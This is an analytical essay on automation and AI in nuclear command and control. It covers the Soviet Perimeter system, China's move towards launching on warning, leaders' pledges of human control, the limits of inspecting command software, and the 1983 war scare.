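Soviet engineers automated detection long before machine learning was practical. On September 26, 1983, a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, concluded that the computer was wrong. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz 2025) also describes a slower Soviet attempt to automate assessment, a computer model called VRYAN that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Fed selective data, it contributed to the war scare of that year. Both cases are good evidence of where Soviet leaders were willing to use computers, but they are more than forty years old and reveal little about the software in Russian command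 posts now.

The broadest public survey for China is Saalman's *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (2026), written for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). She finds few official details and relies heavily on technical papers, media and industry reports. These associate AI with "decision making and situational awareness" in radars, early-warning platforms and two types of bomber. But a manufacturer's statement that its radar uses AI is weak evidence about nuclear command, because the radar may serve only a local air-defence unit.

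Chinese experts have given reasons both to adopt AI and to fear it. Saalman cites a 2018 Tsinghua University report that argues better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information where nuclear powers distrust each other. The report also warns that American AI could find mobile missile launchers and so weaken China's second-strike force. A country with that fear has a motive to speed up its own warning and command. This makes automation more likely, but it does not show at which stage the Chinese military has introduced it.

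North Korea's law of September 2022 provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. Either a machine or officers with standing orders could carry this out. A machine would need reliable sensors to recognise such an attack, and North Korea appears to have few of them, so the law more likely means delegation to officers. In either case, killing Kim Jong Un might not prevent a launch.

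### Perimeter

From the mid-1970s the Soviet Union developed Perimeter, which Western writers later named Dead Hand, to ensure that it could retaliate even if an American attack had killed its leaders. American submarines could hit Moscow within perhaps fifteen minutes, and American warheads were becoming accurate enough to destroy buried command posts.

Soviet leaders would switch Perimeter on in a crisis. As Schwartz and Horowitz describe it, radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors then monitored Soviet territory for a nuclear explosion. If they detected one, the system checked whether it still had a working link to the leadership. If not, it transferred launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

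The bunker crew could then fire command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. As they flew over the country, the rockets would broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. In a test in November 1984, the signal from a command rocket launched an intercontinental missile. The system went on duty in January 1985.

People therefore acted at two points, when they switched Perimeter on and when they fired the rockets. Valery Yarynich, a colonel who had worked on Soviet nuclear communications, said that the designers had considered a crewless version but that the Soviet leadership rejected it. He also argued that Perimeter made a hasty launch less likely, because a leader unsure of a warning could switch the system on and wait, knowing that a reply would follow if the attack proved real.

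The crew had less control over a launch than a diagram of the system would suggest. Officers cut off underground would know little beyond what the system reported, which was that nuclear weapons had exploded and Moscow was no longer responding. They could refuse to launch, but they would have almost no independent evidence on which to base that decision. An analyst who asked only whether a human made the final decision would correctly conclude that one did, but would miss how heavily that decision depended on the system's information.

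The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Yarynich and other specialists described it to Bruce Blair, a former American missile-launch officer who studied nuclear command at the Brookings Institution. Blair revealed it in *The New York Times* in October 1993, almost nine years after it entered service. Some American intelligence analysts may have known more than they could publish, but several former senior officials told the journalist Nicholas Thompson in 2009 that they had never heard of Perimeter.

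American sensors regularly followed Soviet missile tests, but a test flight does not reveal the rules under which a crew may launch. Anyone who recognised the Soviet command rockets could also have wrongly assumed that they served the same purpose as American ones. The United States kept rockets in Missouri that could broadcast launch orders, as a backup radio for a decision that an American leader had already made.

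Meanwhile, American planners were giving more weight to attacks on the Soviet leadership. A directive President Jimmy Carter signed in July 1980 made leaders and their communications important targets. The threat to their lives may have helped to deter them. But any planner who expected their deaths to paralyse the Soviet arsenal was wrong once Perimeter was on duty, because loss of contact with Moscow was one of the conditions for passing launch authority to the crew in a bunker. After 1993 some Americans instead overestimated how automated the system was. Early press reports described a doomsday machine that could fire the arsenal by itself, and many retellings left out the crew.

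The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, was still on duty. No public evidence shows whether engineers have since added machine learning to it. Speakers on *Nukes and AI*, an episode of the ChinaTalk podcast, argue that Russia needs an automated nuclear chain of command and the United States does not. But *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) cites two American strategists, Lowther and McGiffin, who want the United States to build its own Dead Hand to deter an attack on Washington.

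### China's move towards launching on warning

For decades China kept a small nuclear force, stored most of its warheads apart from the missiles, and planned to retaliate only after an attack had landed. It is now acquiring the means to retaliate sooner, a posture the Pentagon's 2025 report on China calls "early warning counterstrike". The report describes infrared satellites that can detect an incoming intercontinental missile within 90 seconds of launch. An alert can reach a command centre within three or four minutes, and large ground radars can then confirm it. The Pentagon also estimates that China has probably put more than 100 solid-fuel missiles, which need no fuelling before launch, into new silos.

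Chinese official texts are consistent with this but don't confirm the details. The November 2025 white paper on arms control repeats China's promise never to use nuclear weapons first, and it lists "strategic early warning" and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is building, as Saalman reports. China sees the two as compatible. A 2013 textbook from the PLA's Academy of Military Science argued that China could launch after confirming that enemy missiles were on their way and still not be the first to use nuclear weapons.

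Launching on warning doesn't require a machine to decide. The United States has long kept the option of launching before enemy warheads land, and the president would have to choose it. But it leaves very little time:

time for the leaders = flight time − time for detection, assessment, transmission and launch

Software that speeds up assessment could give Xi more time to think, so China has a good reason to want it even if it never intends to delegate the decision. China can also save time without AI. According to a study that Saalman cites, orders in a nuclear campaign would probably go directly from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, to the launch units, bypassing the regional joint commands.

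From outside, a faster assessment and a delegated decision can look the same. Suppose American sensors track a Chinese exercise in which a missile leaves its silo 18 minutes after a simulated alert. Assessment takes eight minutes, the leaders' decision six, and transmission and launch four. Two years later the same exercise takes 12 minutes. New software may have cut the assessment to two minutes, or the PLA may have removed the leaders' six minutes by authorising a launch in advance. American sensors would record the same six-minute saving in both cases.

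Intercepted messages from Chinese exercises might help, but the absence of a call to the leadership would prove little. Leaders rarely take part in exercises, and a staff officer may play Xi's role or the script may assume that he has approved. Analysts could learn more from how response times vary. People who deliberate take longer over an ambiguous warning than over a clear one, whereas a fixed rule would probably produce similar times for both. Exercises with false alarms would be more useful still, especially if a launch unit waited for a separate message from Beijing after the warning system had reported an attack.

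The Chinese Communist Party guards its control of the armed forces closely, which makes it hard to imagine Xi giving away the decision on nuclear war. Yet a leadership that distrusts its officers, as the CSET researchers suggest, might trust a program it had approved more than an unvetted colonel. On present public evidence, an American analyst could fairly write that China is very likely automating parts of detection and assessment, and very unlikely to have given a machine authority to launch. Confidence in the second judgement should be low, because it rests mostly on the Party's habits and the absence of public signs.

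### Declarations of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping publicly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". President Trump is not known to have withdrawn from that statement, according to a discussion on Lawfare, an American legal and security site.

The statement covers only the decision. China could comply with it and still let software detect an attack, assess it and recommend a reply. Even Perimeter would arguably have complied, since an officer had to fire the rockets. The United States has used broader language about its own forces. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions, according to *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a summary by the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy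 group. It is still unclear how much human work "informing" requires, since an officer who passes on a machine's assessment without checking it is formally in the loop.

China's wording became less specific a year after the meeting with Biden. Its November 2025 white paper calls for human control of "all relevant weapons systems" without singling out nuclear ones. Saalman sees the change as a sign that China's position is open to ambiguity and revision. The wording may also be broader because the white paper discusses military AI in general, and nuclear weapons may be among the "relevant" systems. The change is weak evidence that Chinese policy has changed, and even weaker evidence that China has altered its nuclear command software.

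Russia was slower to make such a statement. In its national report to the 2026 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, it said it ensures "decisive human involvement and judgment in the field of nuclear weapons". The newsletter *Messages from Moscow* (2026) describes this as apparently Russia's first statement of its kind and calls the wording encouraging. It also quotes Russia's assurance of strict control by the highest military and political leaders. Perimeter is consistent with that assurance only if switching the system on in advance counts as control.

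In December 2024, Russia opposed using "meaningful human control" and similar phrases in international agreements, arguing that international law does not clearly define them, according to the Arms Control Association. The objection has some merit, since SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI–nuclear nexus* (2025) also finds little clarity about what states mean by "human control" or a "human in the loop". But a government that wanted to keep its options open would raise the same objection.

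The newest declaration comes from Trump and Xi's meeting in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him. He first spoke of "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and finally that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

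These versions differ a great deal. A rule for "any" decision would cover a drone's choice of a single target, while a rule for "major" operations might not cover the boat that struck the destroyer. The understanding presumably covers a nuclear strike, which is a major military action on any reading, but Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in the remarks AsiaOne quotes. "Involved" is also weaker than "control", because a general who approves an operation has been involved in it even if software then picks every target.

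Other accounts add little detail. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), Trump says he and Xi agreed it was good to have guardrails for AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for keeping AI under human control, while Trump opposed global rules he thought might constrain it. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that, more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding on military AI would work.

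The three-way meeting with Vladimir Putin on the same day did produce a written declaration. The leaders reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but set no timetable. *Trump, Putin and Xi end historic nuclear summit with no major deal* (Lotz, 2026) lists four areas of agreement, and AI is not among them. The Shenzhen understanding on military AI therefore rests mainly on one American official's description of a private conversation, and that official does not run nuclear forces.

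A government's promise that humans will control its nuclear launches should change an estimate very little, as an example using Bayes's rule shows. Suppose an analyst is 90% sure that people make the launch decision in a given country. Assume that a government that keeps people in charge would make the promise 95% of the time, and that one that had secretly automated the decision would make it 80% of the time, since it would also have strong reasons to do so. The likelihood ratio is then about 1.2, and the promise raises the analyst's confidence from 90% to a little over 91%.

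The promises may still be useful for other reasons. Officers who oppose an automatic system can cite their president's words, and diplomats can ask what the words mean. Trump and Xi agreed in September to set up a channel on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and diplomats might be able to ask there. A more detailed promise would also be better evidence, because a state that planned to break it would be more likely to be caught. Nuclear-armed states have shown little interest in making more detailed promises. In 2025, the UN General Assembly passed Mexico's resolution on AI and nuclear decisions over the opposition of Russia and other nuclear-armed states, as *Messages from Moscow* notes.

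### What an inspection could confirm

Arms control inspectors have experience counting physical objects. Under New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, they visited bases and checked the numbers of missiles and warheads. Nuclear command software would be much harder to inspect, even if the host country cooperated.

Inspectors could confirm some physical facts, such as that two officers have to turn keys before a missile receives power, or that no cable joins the warning computers to the launch circuits. They could also watch a test in which the warning system reports an attack and nothing happens until the crew acts. The test would prove that the equipment can work under human control, but not that it always does, because the host could connect a cable or change a setting after the inspectors left.

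Inspectors could also check whether a program had changed. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of the software, called a hash, which almost any alteration would change. If a state registered the hash of its approved launch software, inspectors could later confirm that a particular machine still held the same version. But they would not learn what the software does, or whether another machine could send a launch order. Every legitimate update would also change the hash, so the state would have to explain the new version or ask the inspectors to trust it.

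Reading the code would answer more questions. Engineers may be able to prove that a small program with fixed rules never sends a launch command without a signal from the crew's keys, but they could not give the same kind of assurance about a large learned model that assesses warnings. Nuclear powers are unlikely to show either program to a rival, since the rival could search the code for ways to disable the system.

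Inspection is also better at finding automation than at ruling it out. A single hidden link from a warning computer to a missile would prove automation, but inspectors could easily miss it. If only one of 20 command posts contained such a link and inspectors visited five at random, they would have a 75 percent chance of missing it. Nor would inspecting software show what orders officers have received. Inspectors in a Perimeter bunker would have found a human crew with control of the rockets, but they would have needed the crew's written instructions to learn when it was supposed to fire them.

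### Threatening to let a machine decide

A state may want its rivals to believe that a machine will launch its nuclear weapons. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite the destruction of one's own country. Schwartz and Horowitz compare the problem to the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window can no longer swerve, so the other has to. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer similarly gives up the ability to back down, since fear of a ruinous nuclear war would not stop the computer from launching.

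Schwartz and Horowitz tested the idea on people in Britain. In their 2030 scenario, Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version the decision to launch stays with him, while in the other Russian AI systems will launch automatically if early-warning sensors detect the NATO attack. In both, British and American intelligence agencies confirm that he has given the order, and in the automated version they also confirm that the system is on.

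In September 2023, 800 members of the public each read one of the two versions. The researchers then removed a sentence about whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision, because it might have exaggerated the contrast between them, and about 1,060 more people took part in February 2024. In October 2024, 117 members of the British parliament read both versions in random order.

| Effect of automation | Public, 2023 | Public, 2024 | Members of parliament |
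|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | up 12.3 points | up | up 0.6 points (not significant) |
| Willingness to cross the line | lower; 20% strongly opposed crossing it, against 10.9% | lower (not significant) | support down about 9 points |
| Perceived chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon by mistake | up more than 13 points | up | up 1.6 points (not significant) |

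The results support the theory only in part. The public thought an automated threat was more likely to be carried out. The politicians put the chance at about 39% whether or not the threat was automated, but they were still less willing to defy an automated one. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates when a machine was involved, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters.

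Making the threat explicit mattered more than automating it. Before reading either version of the nuclear threat, participants read a scenario in which Putin warned NATO off without mentioning nuclear weapons. On a seven-point scale of opposition to crossing the line, an explicit nuclear threat raised the politicians' opposition by 0.39 points, and automation added 0.18. A leader trying to frighten the British parliament could therefore get about two-thirds of the combined effect with an explicit threat alone.

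The figures for accidents raise a further problem for the theory. The benefit of giving in is the reduction in risk that it buys:

benefit of giving in = chance of nuclear use if NATO crosses the line − chance of nuclear use if it does not

In the 2023 study, automation raised the perceived chance of nuclear use after a crossing by about 12 points and the perceived chance of a mistaken launch without one by about 13. Because the two risks rose by nearly the same amount, automation gave participants no more reason, on this calculation, to give in. A faulty system might launch at them anyway. Schwartz and Horowitz think the fear of an accident could itself push a target to back down, and perhaps it did. But that is a guess about how frightened people behave, and a government with time to think might instead decide to disable the system or prepare for war.

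Real officials would also be less sure than the participants that the system was on. If the 12-point effect is proportional to a government's confidence that the threat is genuine, a government that sees a one-in-five chance of that would raise its estimate of nuclear use by only about 2.5 points. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that such doubt could weaken the threat but leave its exact effect to later research.

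The experiments therefore give moderate evidence that a state could gain some leverage over British opinion if people believed it had automated a nuclear threat, but much weaker evidence about what a cabinet would do in a real crisis. Even in the 2023 study, between 42% and 47% of the public supported crossing Putin's line.

A state could gain the advantage of automation by bluffing, without the danger that a machine might really fire, so American analysts have reason to distrust claims of automation. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president, reminded Trump of Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, during a public quarrel. The next day Trump said that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move closer. Medvedev's remark was not evidence that anyone had switched the system on, and it did not make Trump back down. The Soviet leaders who built Perimeter kept it secret, which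 suggests that they wanted to be sure of retaliating and were not trying to make an opponent back down.

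## Judging how a rival reads American AI

Chinese analysts also assess American AI, and their conclusions affect how China would handle its nuclear forces in a crisis. If Chinese leaders think American software can find their missiles, they have reason to move the missiles out of their bases, put them on higher alert or prepare to launch sooner. American analysts would see the movement in satellite images but would have to infer the reason for it.

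Suppose that on the day after the explosion near the reef, mobile missile launchers drive out of several Chinese garrisons. An analyst considers three explanations and uses Bayes's rule, with invented figures:

| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of seeing the launchers leave | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| China is preparing a nuclear attack | 5% | 90% | 16% |
| China fears an attack and is hiding its missiles | 25% | 80% | 71% |
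| Neither; the movement is routine | 70% | 5% | 13% |

An analyst who never thought of the second explanation would consider only the other two and, from the same evidence, put the probability of an attack at 56%. In the official vocabulary, that omission changes the assessment from "very unlikely" to "likely".

A rival acting out of fear can still be dangerous, because a government that expects to lose its missiles may decide to fire them first. Analysts therefore also need to judge how frightened it is.

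### The security dilemma

The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950. A state arms to make itself safer, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and everyone may end up worse off even though nobody wanted a war. Robert Jervis explained in a 1978 article that the dilemma is most severe when attacking is easier than defending and when weapons for attack and defence look alike. The first condition means each side gains by moving first, and the second means a state cannot show peaceful intentions by what it buys. Software that finds mobile launchers worsens the dilemma in both ways, because it makes a first strike more promising and a state that only wanted better warning of an attack might buy the same program.

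In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two models of how conflicts grow. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state probes for weakness, and others should stand firm. In the spiral model, frightened states mistake each other's precautions for aggression, and standing firm makes the conflict worse. Much of a rival's behavior fits both models, which call for opposite policies.

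Jervis also listed errors that officials make repeatedly. They fit new information to what they already believe. They think a rival government is more united and calculating than it is, so a local commander's blunder looks like part of a plan. Because they know they mean no harm, they assume the rival knows it too. If the rival arms anyway, they conclude that it is aggressive. An American officer who knows that the Navy bought a tracking program to protect its aircraft carriers may never imagine that a Chinese officer sees it as a way to disarm China.

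American planners ask how China would react to American actions. Morris (2026) recalls in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* hearing the question at a recent conference on the PLA, usually about a move of American forces or a strike on a particular place. The question is harder to answer for software, because China can see an aircraft carrier arrive but has to guess what an unannounced program can do, and will react to that guess.

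### What Chinese researchers write

On November 23, 2026, Chris Buckley, chief China correspondent of *The New York Times*, published a review of more than 100 recent Chinese studies in the newspaper. *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the researchers warn AI could help American forces detect, track and strike China's missiles faster. Gerald Brown, a former State Department analyst, told Buckley that Beijing thinks AI is making it much harder for the missiles to survive. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security said that the American lead in advanced chips adds to the worry.

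Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science in Beijing wrote that AI and other technologies could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making time, usually 15 to 30 minutes, to 90 seconds or less. Neither Stanciuc nor the other press accounts give a calculation behind this forecast of American procedure.

*بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026), an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, retells the claim differently, presenting the 90 seconds as the time that leaders in general would have to decide in a nuclear crisis. But a faster decision in Washington would not shorten an American missile's flight, so Xi would have less time to respond only if the United States also found its targets sooner, fired from closer or delayed China's detection of the launch.

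American policy does not suggest 90 seconds either. The United States has promised to keep a human in the loop since at least the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which SIPRI (2026) cites, and people need time to check things. A Chinese planner might reply that a president can change the policy without telling anyone.

The studies are good evidence of what Chinese researchers worry about, but much weaker evidence of what Xi believes. Noude (2026), in *Nucléaire : l'armée chinoise craint que l'IA des États-Unis ne détruise ses missiles*, points out that the review contains fears and forecasts but no official statement from Beijing. Like other Chinese military writers, the researchers may be arguing for a budget or following the party line. The 100 studies are also not independent evidence if they cite one another or the same American reports.

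An analyst can break the inference into steps. Suppose she is 90% sure that the authors mean what they write, 60% sure that their view, if sincere, reached the top leaders, and 60% sure that leaders who heard it agreed. The chance that all three are true is about one in three. Xi may also have reached the same belief another way, such as through Chinese spies' reports on American programmes.

The worry has lasted for years, so it is less likely to be part of a campaign against one American policy. In 2018, the Tsinghua University report that Saalman cites warned that AI could find mobile launchers. European Leadership Network's *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control* (2023) annotated a "growing Chinese-language literature" on military AI three years before Buckley's review.

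Chinese researchers also worry about China's own use of AI. According to Al Bayan, a study published this year by two military institutes warns that algorithms could magnify false data in a crisis and push commanders into disastrous decisions. It is unclear how far Xi shares that caution. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, contrasts Xi's conduct with the position of the military's own newspaper, which has for years been making "a promise it may no longer be able to keep".

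What China builds is better evidence than what its researchers write, because building costs far more. China has about 620 nuclear warheads, and forecasters widely expect about 1,000 by 2030. It has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts, and in July it test-fired a long-range missile from a submarine. But either fear or ambition could explain all of this. Carnegie Endowment (2024) describes experts as divided over whether China is responding to perceived American threats, such as missile defences and precise conventional weapons, or has revisionist aims.

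China's new missile silos are particularly weak evidence that it fears American AI. Outside researchers found them in commercial satellite images in 2021, while China was still building them, so locating them doesn't require advanced software. But the silos would suit a government that had lost faith in hiding its missiles and planned to launch them on warning.

### Golden Dome

ODNI has published a judgement on a related Chinese fear about Golden Dome, the Trump administration's planned missile defence of the United States, which would include weapons in space. It says Chinese officials "probably fear" that the system will make Washington readier to start military action against China in a crisis, and that this fear is "likely" leading China to concentrate on international arms control talks, particularly about the parts of the system in space.

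"Probably" and "likely" both mean a 55–80% chance. If the second judgement assumes the first is correct, the chance that both are true is only 30–64%. A reader who took the whole sentence as "likely" would be too sure of it.

ODNI also applies Jervis's idea to American satellites. It expects that making the satellites safer and more capable will "pose a security dilemma" for competitors, and will probably push those competitors towards new weapons and more aggressive strategies. It says Russia regards American long-range precision weapons and future missile defences as threats to its nuclear deterrent. ODNI makes no similar judgement about what rivals fear in its section on AI.

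For a Chinese planner, missile defence and AI tracking are parts of one problem:

missiles that arrive = missiles in the force × share that survives the first strike × share that gets past the defences

If a first strike destroys 90% of a force of 200 missiles and defences stop three-quarters of the rest, five arrive. If better tracking raises the share destroyed to 95%, only two or three arrive. An American official may think the threat of losing five cities, or even two, would deter any president, but a Chinese official can't be sure that a president in a crisis would agree, or would believe the estimate.

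### Could AI find the missiles?

Hunting for mobile launchers has a poor record. In 1991, American and allied aircraft spent weeks searching the Iraqi desert for the trucks that launched Scud missiles. The Gulf War Air Power Survey, which the US Air Force commissioned, found no indisputable proof that aircraft had destroyed any of them. Sensors have improved greatly since then. Radar satellites can now take images at night and through cloud, and they produce far more than people could examine.

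Machine learning helps most with processing the large volume of images. A program can search every image for shapes like a launcher, detect that a garrison's gates have opened, and compare the image with intercepted radio signals. But it can produce many false alarms when other vehicles far outnumber launchers. Suppose a region contains 100 launchers and 50,000 trucks of similar size, and a program correctly identifies 95% of the launchers but also mistakes 1% of the trucks for launchers. It would flag 95 launchers and 500 trucks, so only about 16% of its alarms would be real.

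A second sensor with the same error rates can remove most of the false alarms if its mistakes are independent of the first sensor's. About 90 launchers and five trucks would pass both tests, so 95% of the remaining alarms would be real. This is the best technical argument for the Chinese fear, because AI is well suited to combining sensors. Decoys are the best counterargument, because a good decoy looks like a launcher to both sensors, which means their mistakes are no longer independent. China can also keep launchers in tunnels, where neither sensor can detect them.

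The 90-second claim is partly persuasive here because the target also moves. Suppose an American missile needs 15 minutes to arrive and a launcher travels at 40 kilometres an hour. If the decision to fire takes 20 minutes, the launcher can be anywhere within 23 kilometres of where the satellite saw it, an area of about 1,700 square kilometres. If the decision takes 90 seconds, the area shrinks to about 380 square kilometres. A launcher that has to stay on roads has fewer places to go, and American forces could shrink the area further by tracking it continuously and redirecting weapons in flight. Without continuous tracking, the launcher could still move unobserved during the 15-minute flight, even if the decision were instant.

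An attacker would also have to succeed against many launchers. If each of 50 launchers has an independent 95% chance of being found and destroyed, the chance of destroying them all is about 8%, and on average two or three survive. A shared weakness, such as an error in the attacker's software, could let many more escape.

For submarines, much of the answer is that, as Horowitz points out, it is hard to put enough sensors under water. China still has some reason to worry, because its missile submarines have a reputation for being noisier than American ones, and an American submarine might follow one from port using decades-old methods.

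So the fear looks exaggerated given what AI can do now, but reasonable given how tracking may improve. China has to plan for the American forces of the 2030s, because missiles and submarines take years to build.

### The war scare of 1983

American analysts faced a similar problem in the early 1980s, when Soviet officials said that the United States might be preparing a nuclear attack. The fullest official account, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board's *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), draws on hundreds of documents and interviews with more than 75 American and British officials. The National Security Archive (2015), a research group in Washington, published the report after a 12-year fight for its release.

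In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, ordered its stations abroad to look for signs of a surprise nuclear attack. The programme was called RYaN, after the Russian initials for nuclear missile attack. By February 1983 Moscow thought a strike would come only seven to ten days after NATO's preliminary decision to attack. It required stations to report every two weeks, even if they had nothing new.

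Moscow wanted reports of possible signs of an imminent attack, including movements of money and gold on Wall Street and activity at slaughterhouses and post offices. KGB officers in London thought no attack was imminent, but they reported whatever matched the list, including a local campaign for blood donors. Headquarters praised that report as especially interesting. The reports usually reached Moscow without sources or context, so they seemed to confirm what headquarters already feared.

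The KGB also had a computer model, VRYAN, which it began using in 1979. The model held 40,000 weighted pieces of data, chosen from the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. About 200 employees entered data into it, and the Politburo, the Soviet Union's ruling committee, reportedly received the results monthly.

The model scored the Soviet Union against the United States, which was fixed at 100. The experts considered the Soviet Union safe at 60 and preferred 70. At 40, they would have to tell the leadership that they could no longer guarantee the country's security. By 1984 the Soviet score was 45. A partly censored passage mentions a pre-emptive Soviet attack within weeks of a fall below 40, but the board found no sign that the model was tied to military plans.

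The score measured relative strength, and the KGB assumed that a much stronger America might attack. Growth in the American economy could therefore look like a growing danger of war.

The fear had some basis. Later American simulations that imitated the model suggested that after a surprise attack, the Soviet Union could have delivered only about a quarter of the 6,100 warheads its war plans required. Those roughly 1,500 warheads would still have destroyed the United States as a functioning country, but Soviet planners judged survival by a much higher standard. The Soviet Navy had also learned through the Walker spy ring how well the Americans could track its submarines.

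Other parts of the fear were based on mistakes. NATO was about to deploy the Pershing II missile in West Germany. Its range was 1,800 kilometres, too short to reach Moscow, but Warsaw Pact sources put it at 2,500. By Soviet estimates, the missile cut the warning of a first strike on Moscow to about eight minutes. Like the 90-second claim, this was a belief about American speed that could affect Soviet behaviour without being true.

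From November 7 to 11, 1983, NATO held Able Archer, its yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. That year's script took NATO forces through every stage from normal readiness to general alert. In response, the Soviet Union raised the alert level of its air units in East Germany and Poland, stopped flight training, moved nuclear weapons to units by helicopter, and flew more than 36 intelligence missions. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, then a senior American air intelligence officer in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in turn. The board called this advice fortunate but ill-informed, because nobody had told him how worried Soviet leaders might be.

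### How the 1984 estimates went wrong

American intelligence did not address the war scare in a national estimate until May 1984. The analysts concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict or confrontation with the United States", and in August they repeated this almost word for word. They thought Soviet talk of war was propaganda, meant mainly to discredit American policy and encourage the peace movement in the West.

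The analysts had reasons for this view. The Soviet Union badly wanted to stop the new missiles in Europe, and frightening Western voters might have helped. The analysts also saw no general mobilisation. They argued that by alerting only selected air units, Moscow had "clearly revealed" that it did not expect an attack.

The board thought this argument was much weaker than the analysts claimed. A government that feared an attack but did not want to provoke one might also alert a few units quietly. If a calm government was just as likely as a fearful one to order a limited alert during a large exercise, analysts could not tell from the alert whether the government was afraid. Some analysts had also assumed that units they knew nothing about had stayed at normal readiness.

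William Casey, the director of central intelligence, had a better test. In June 1984 he sent President Reagan a list of unusual Soviet measures and pointed out how much they cost. The Soviet Union had stopped using military transport for the harvest, extended conscripts' service and turned tractor factories over to tanks, all of which cost far more than propaganda. Casey said these costs gave the Soviet warnings a genuineness that intelligence reports often missed, though he did not conclude that the fear was certainly real.

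Reagan found the list "really scary". His national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, was less convinced, partly because he knew the idea of an American first strike was preposterous. McFarlane made the error Jervis described, since the Soviet leaders did not know what he knew about American intentions.

Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who had been working for Britain, escaped from the Soviet Union in 1985 and described RYaN in detail. American intelligence accepted in 1988 that high-level political concern lay behind the programme, but only in a tightly restricted annex to an estimate. A more widely read estimate that year repeated the earlier doubts.

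The board mainly criticized the analysts' method. It wanted them to rate each plausible explanation on how probable it was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. In 1984 an analyst might reasonably have rated real Soviet fear as the least probable explanation. But if the fear was real and American commanders ignored it, an exercise or a redeployment could have set off the Soviet warning system. A president who saw both ratings could have ordered a quieter exercise without believing that the Soviet leaders were afraid.

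### How dangerous was it?

The board wrote that the United States might have put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger" in 1983. Several historians think this exaggerates the danger. Vojtech Mastny argued in 2009 that Soviet intelligence knew NATO well enough to recognise an exercise. Simon Miles, in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), argued from former Eastern bloc archives that RYaN was still at an early stage in 1983 and that Soviet leaders did not take Able Archer for an attack. On this account, the alerted aircraft were a normal precaution by armed forces that watched every large NATO exercise.

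The board's evidence is compatible with that view. The board admitted that it was hard to judge how worried the Soviets were about Able Archer, and American intelligence saw no large-scale preparations for war. Gordievsky's colleagues in London did not believe that an attack was coming. Parts of the report are still censored, so outsiders can't check all of its evidence.

The evidence that Soviet leaders feared American intentions in those years is fairly strong, but the evidence that they came close to launching missiles during the November exercise is weak. In June 1983 the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, told the American envoy Averell Harriman that the two countries were approaching a "dangerous 'red line'" of nuclear war through miscalculation, according to Harriman's notes, which the National Security Archive (2013) published. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, finds signs of both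 bluster and real worry in the documents.

The criticism of the 1984 estimates holds even if Miles is right about Able Archer. The analysts admitted that they knew little about how the Politburo made decisions, yet they wrote "we believe strongly" about what its members feared. In today's terms, they should have stated low confidence in that judgment.

### Different ideas of deterrence

A rival may also mean something different by deterrence. Americans mostly use the word to mean threatening a cost so that an opponent does not act. Zatsepina (2026), in *Waltzing into uncertainty*, describes a wider Russian concept, "strategic deterrence", which continues through peace and war and combines military with non-military measures. The Russian defence ministry's encyclopaedia includes the use of force among these measures. Russia could therefore intend a limited strike to deter something worse,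 while American officers would probably see the strike as a failure of deterrence. The usual Chinese term, *weishe*, covers pressing an opponent to do something as well as to refrain from it.

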